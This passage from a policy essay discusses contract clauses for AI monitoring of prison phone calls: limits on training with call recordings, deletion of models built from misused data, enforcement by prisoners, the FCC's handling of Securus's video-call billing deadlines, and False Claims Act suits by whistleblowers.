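| Penalties | Deductions are automatic and exceed what the vendor saves by breaking the term. | Unfilled nursing posts |
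| Insolvency | The vendor carries insurance that pays injured people directly, and its parent company and any successor guarantee its debts. | Corizon and Wellpath |
| Termination | The buyer may switch off the AI without a fee and without losing other services. | Phones and monitoring in one package |

The training clause would nearly ban training on phone calls, because both speakers would have to agree. A vendor could object that its speech recognition will then stay poor at understanding prisoners, and Black callers already suffer most from transcription errors. The vendor could avoid that by paying volunteers, inside and outside prison, to record speech for training. The clause would also let the buyer keep a few hundred real calls for testing, provided the vendor never gets them.

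If the company deleted only the recordings, it would keep the benefit of having misused them, because they have already shaped the model. There is a precedent for deleting the model too. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

Some exceptions are necessary. During a criminal inquiry, an investigator may need to delay telling a prisoner about an error, and courts may need recordings that the vendor would otherwise delete. In both cases the inspector should know about the delay and be able to end it.

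Small jails will struggle to negotiate these clauses. A sheriff with 40 prisoners cannot make a national company rewrite its standard terms, and the company could decline to bid. A state could negotiate one contract that its counties are free to join, or require the clauses by law so that every bidder faces the same cost. Prices would probably rise somewhat. If callers pay the increase, families will be paying for protection against the buyer's own system, so the buyer should pay it instead.

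### Enforcement by people other than the buyer

Prisoners and the people they call have the strongest interest in enforcing these clauses, but American courts usually presume that members of the public can't sue over a government contract unless it gives them that right. Another clause could grant it by naming the people subject to the system as beneficiaries who may enforce the terms on training, incidents and deletion. The clause should also set a fixed payment for each breach, because few lawyers would otherwise take a case about one misused phone call.

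Without such a clause, prisoners need another legal basis to sue. Shoemaker and another woman filed a proposed class action in March 2026 against the head of Tennessee's prison system, arguing that the state took their property without compensation. That argument may work for songs they had paid for, but it would be harder to apply to a recording that a company used to train a model, because the prisoner never owned the recording.

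Regulators can act without waiting for the buyer or the prisoner, and the FCC's treatment of Securus shows the value and the weakness of this. The FCC's rules require companies to charge for video calls by the minute, so that a family doesn't pay for 20 minutes when the call drops after five. Securus missed the original deadline of November 2024 because its systems could bill only by the session, and the FCC gave it until September 2025. A general postponement then eased the pressure on Securus to comply. In December 2025 it asked for a further extension to April 2027.

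Securus's rival ViaPath objected that Securus's customers would still be paying by the session after every other company had switched, and accused Securus of promoting its video service in new bids. In March 2026 Securus shortened the extension it was requesting, to July 2026. It also offered to lower its session prices to the equivalent of the new caps and to refund unused time at any facility it had not converted by July. The FCC accepted and made the promises binding. ViaPath's objection may not have caused the change, but a competitor that has already paid to comply has a good reason to report one that hasn't. Governments could use that incentive by letting losing bidders challenge a vendor's claims about accuracy.

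Regulators can also abandon their own rules. In 2025 the FCC declined in court to defend its 2024 rules on the day it issued their replacement (Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Urges Court to Pause Prison Phone Case as Agency Changes Rules*). Securus and a smaller company, Pay Tel, had sued to overturn the 2024 order, but moved to drop the case in February 2026, with higher rate caps on the way (Broadband Breakfast's *Securus, Pay Tel Looking to Drop Legal Challenge to Prison Phone Rates* (2026)). Advocacy groups were left to continue defending the lower prices.

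A vendor's employees may know about a breach before any of these people do. Under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, a private person can sue a company that knowingly bills the government on false grounds and keep part of any money recovered. If a vendor had to certify its error rates to get paid, an engineer who knew the figures were false could sue even if the prison was content with the product. The law covers federal money, but many states have similar laws. Such laws would not help if the vendor truthfully reported that its system performed badly and the prison kept using it.
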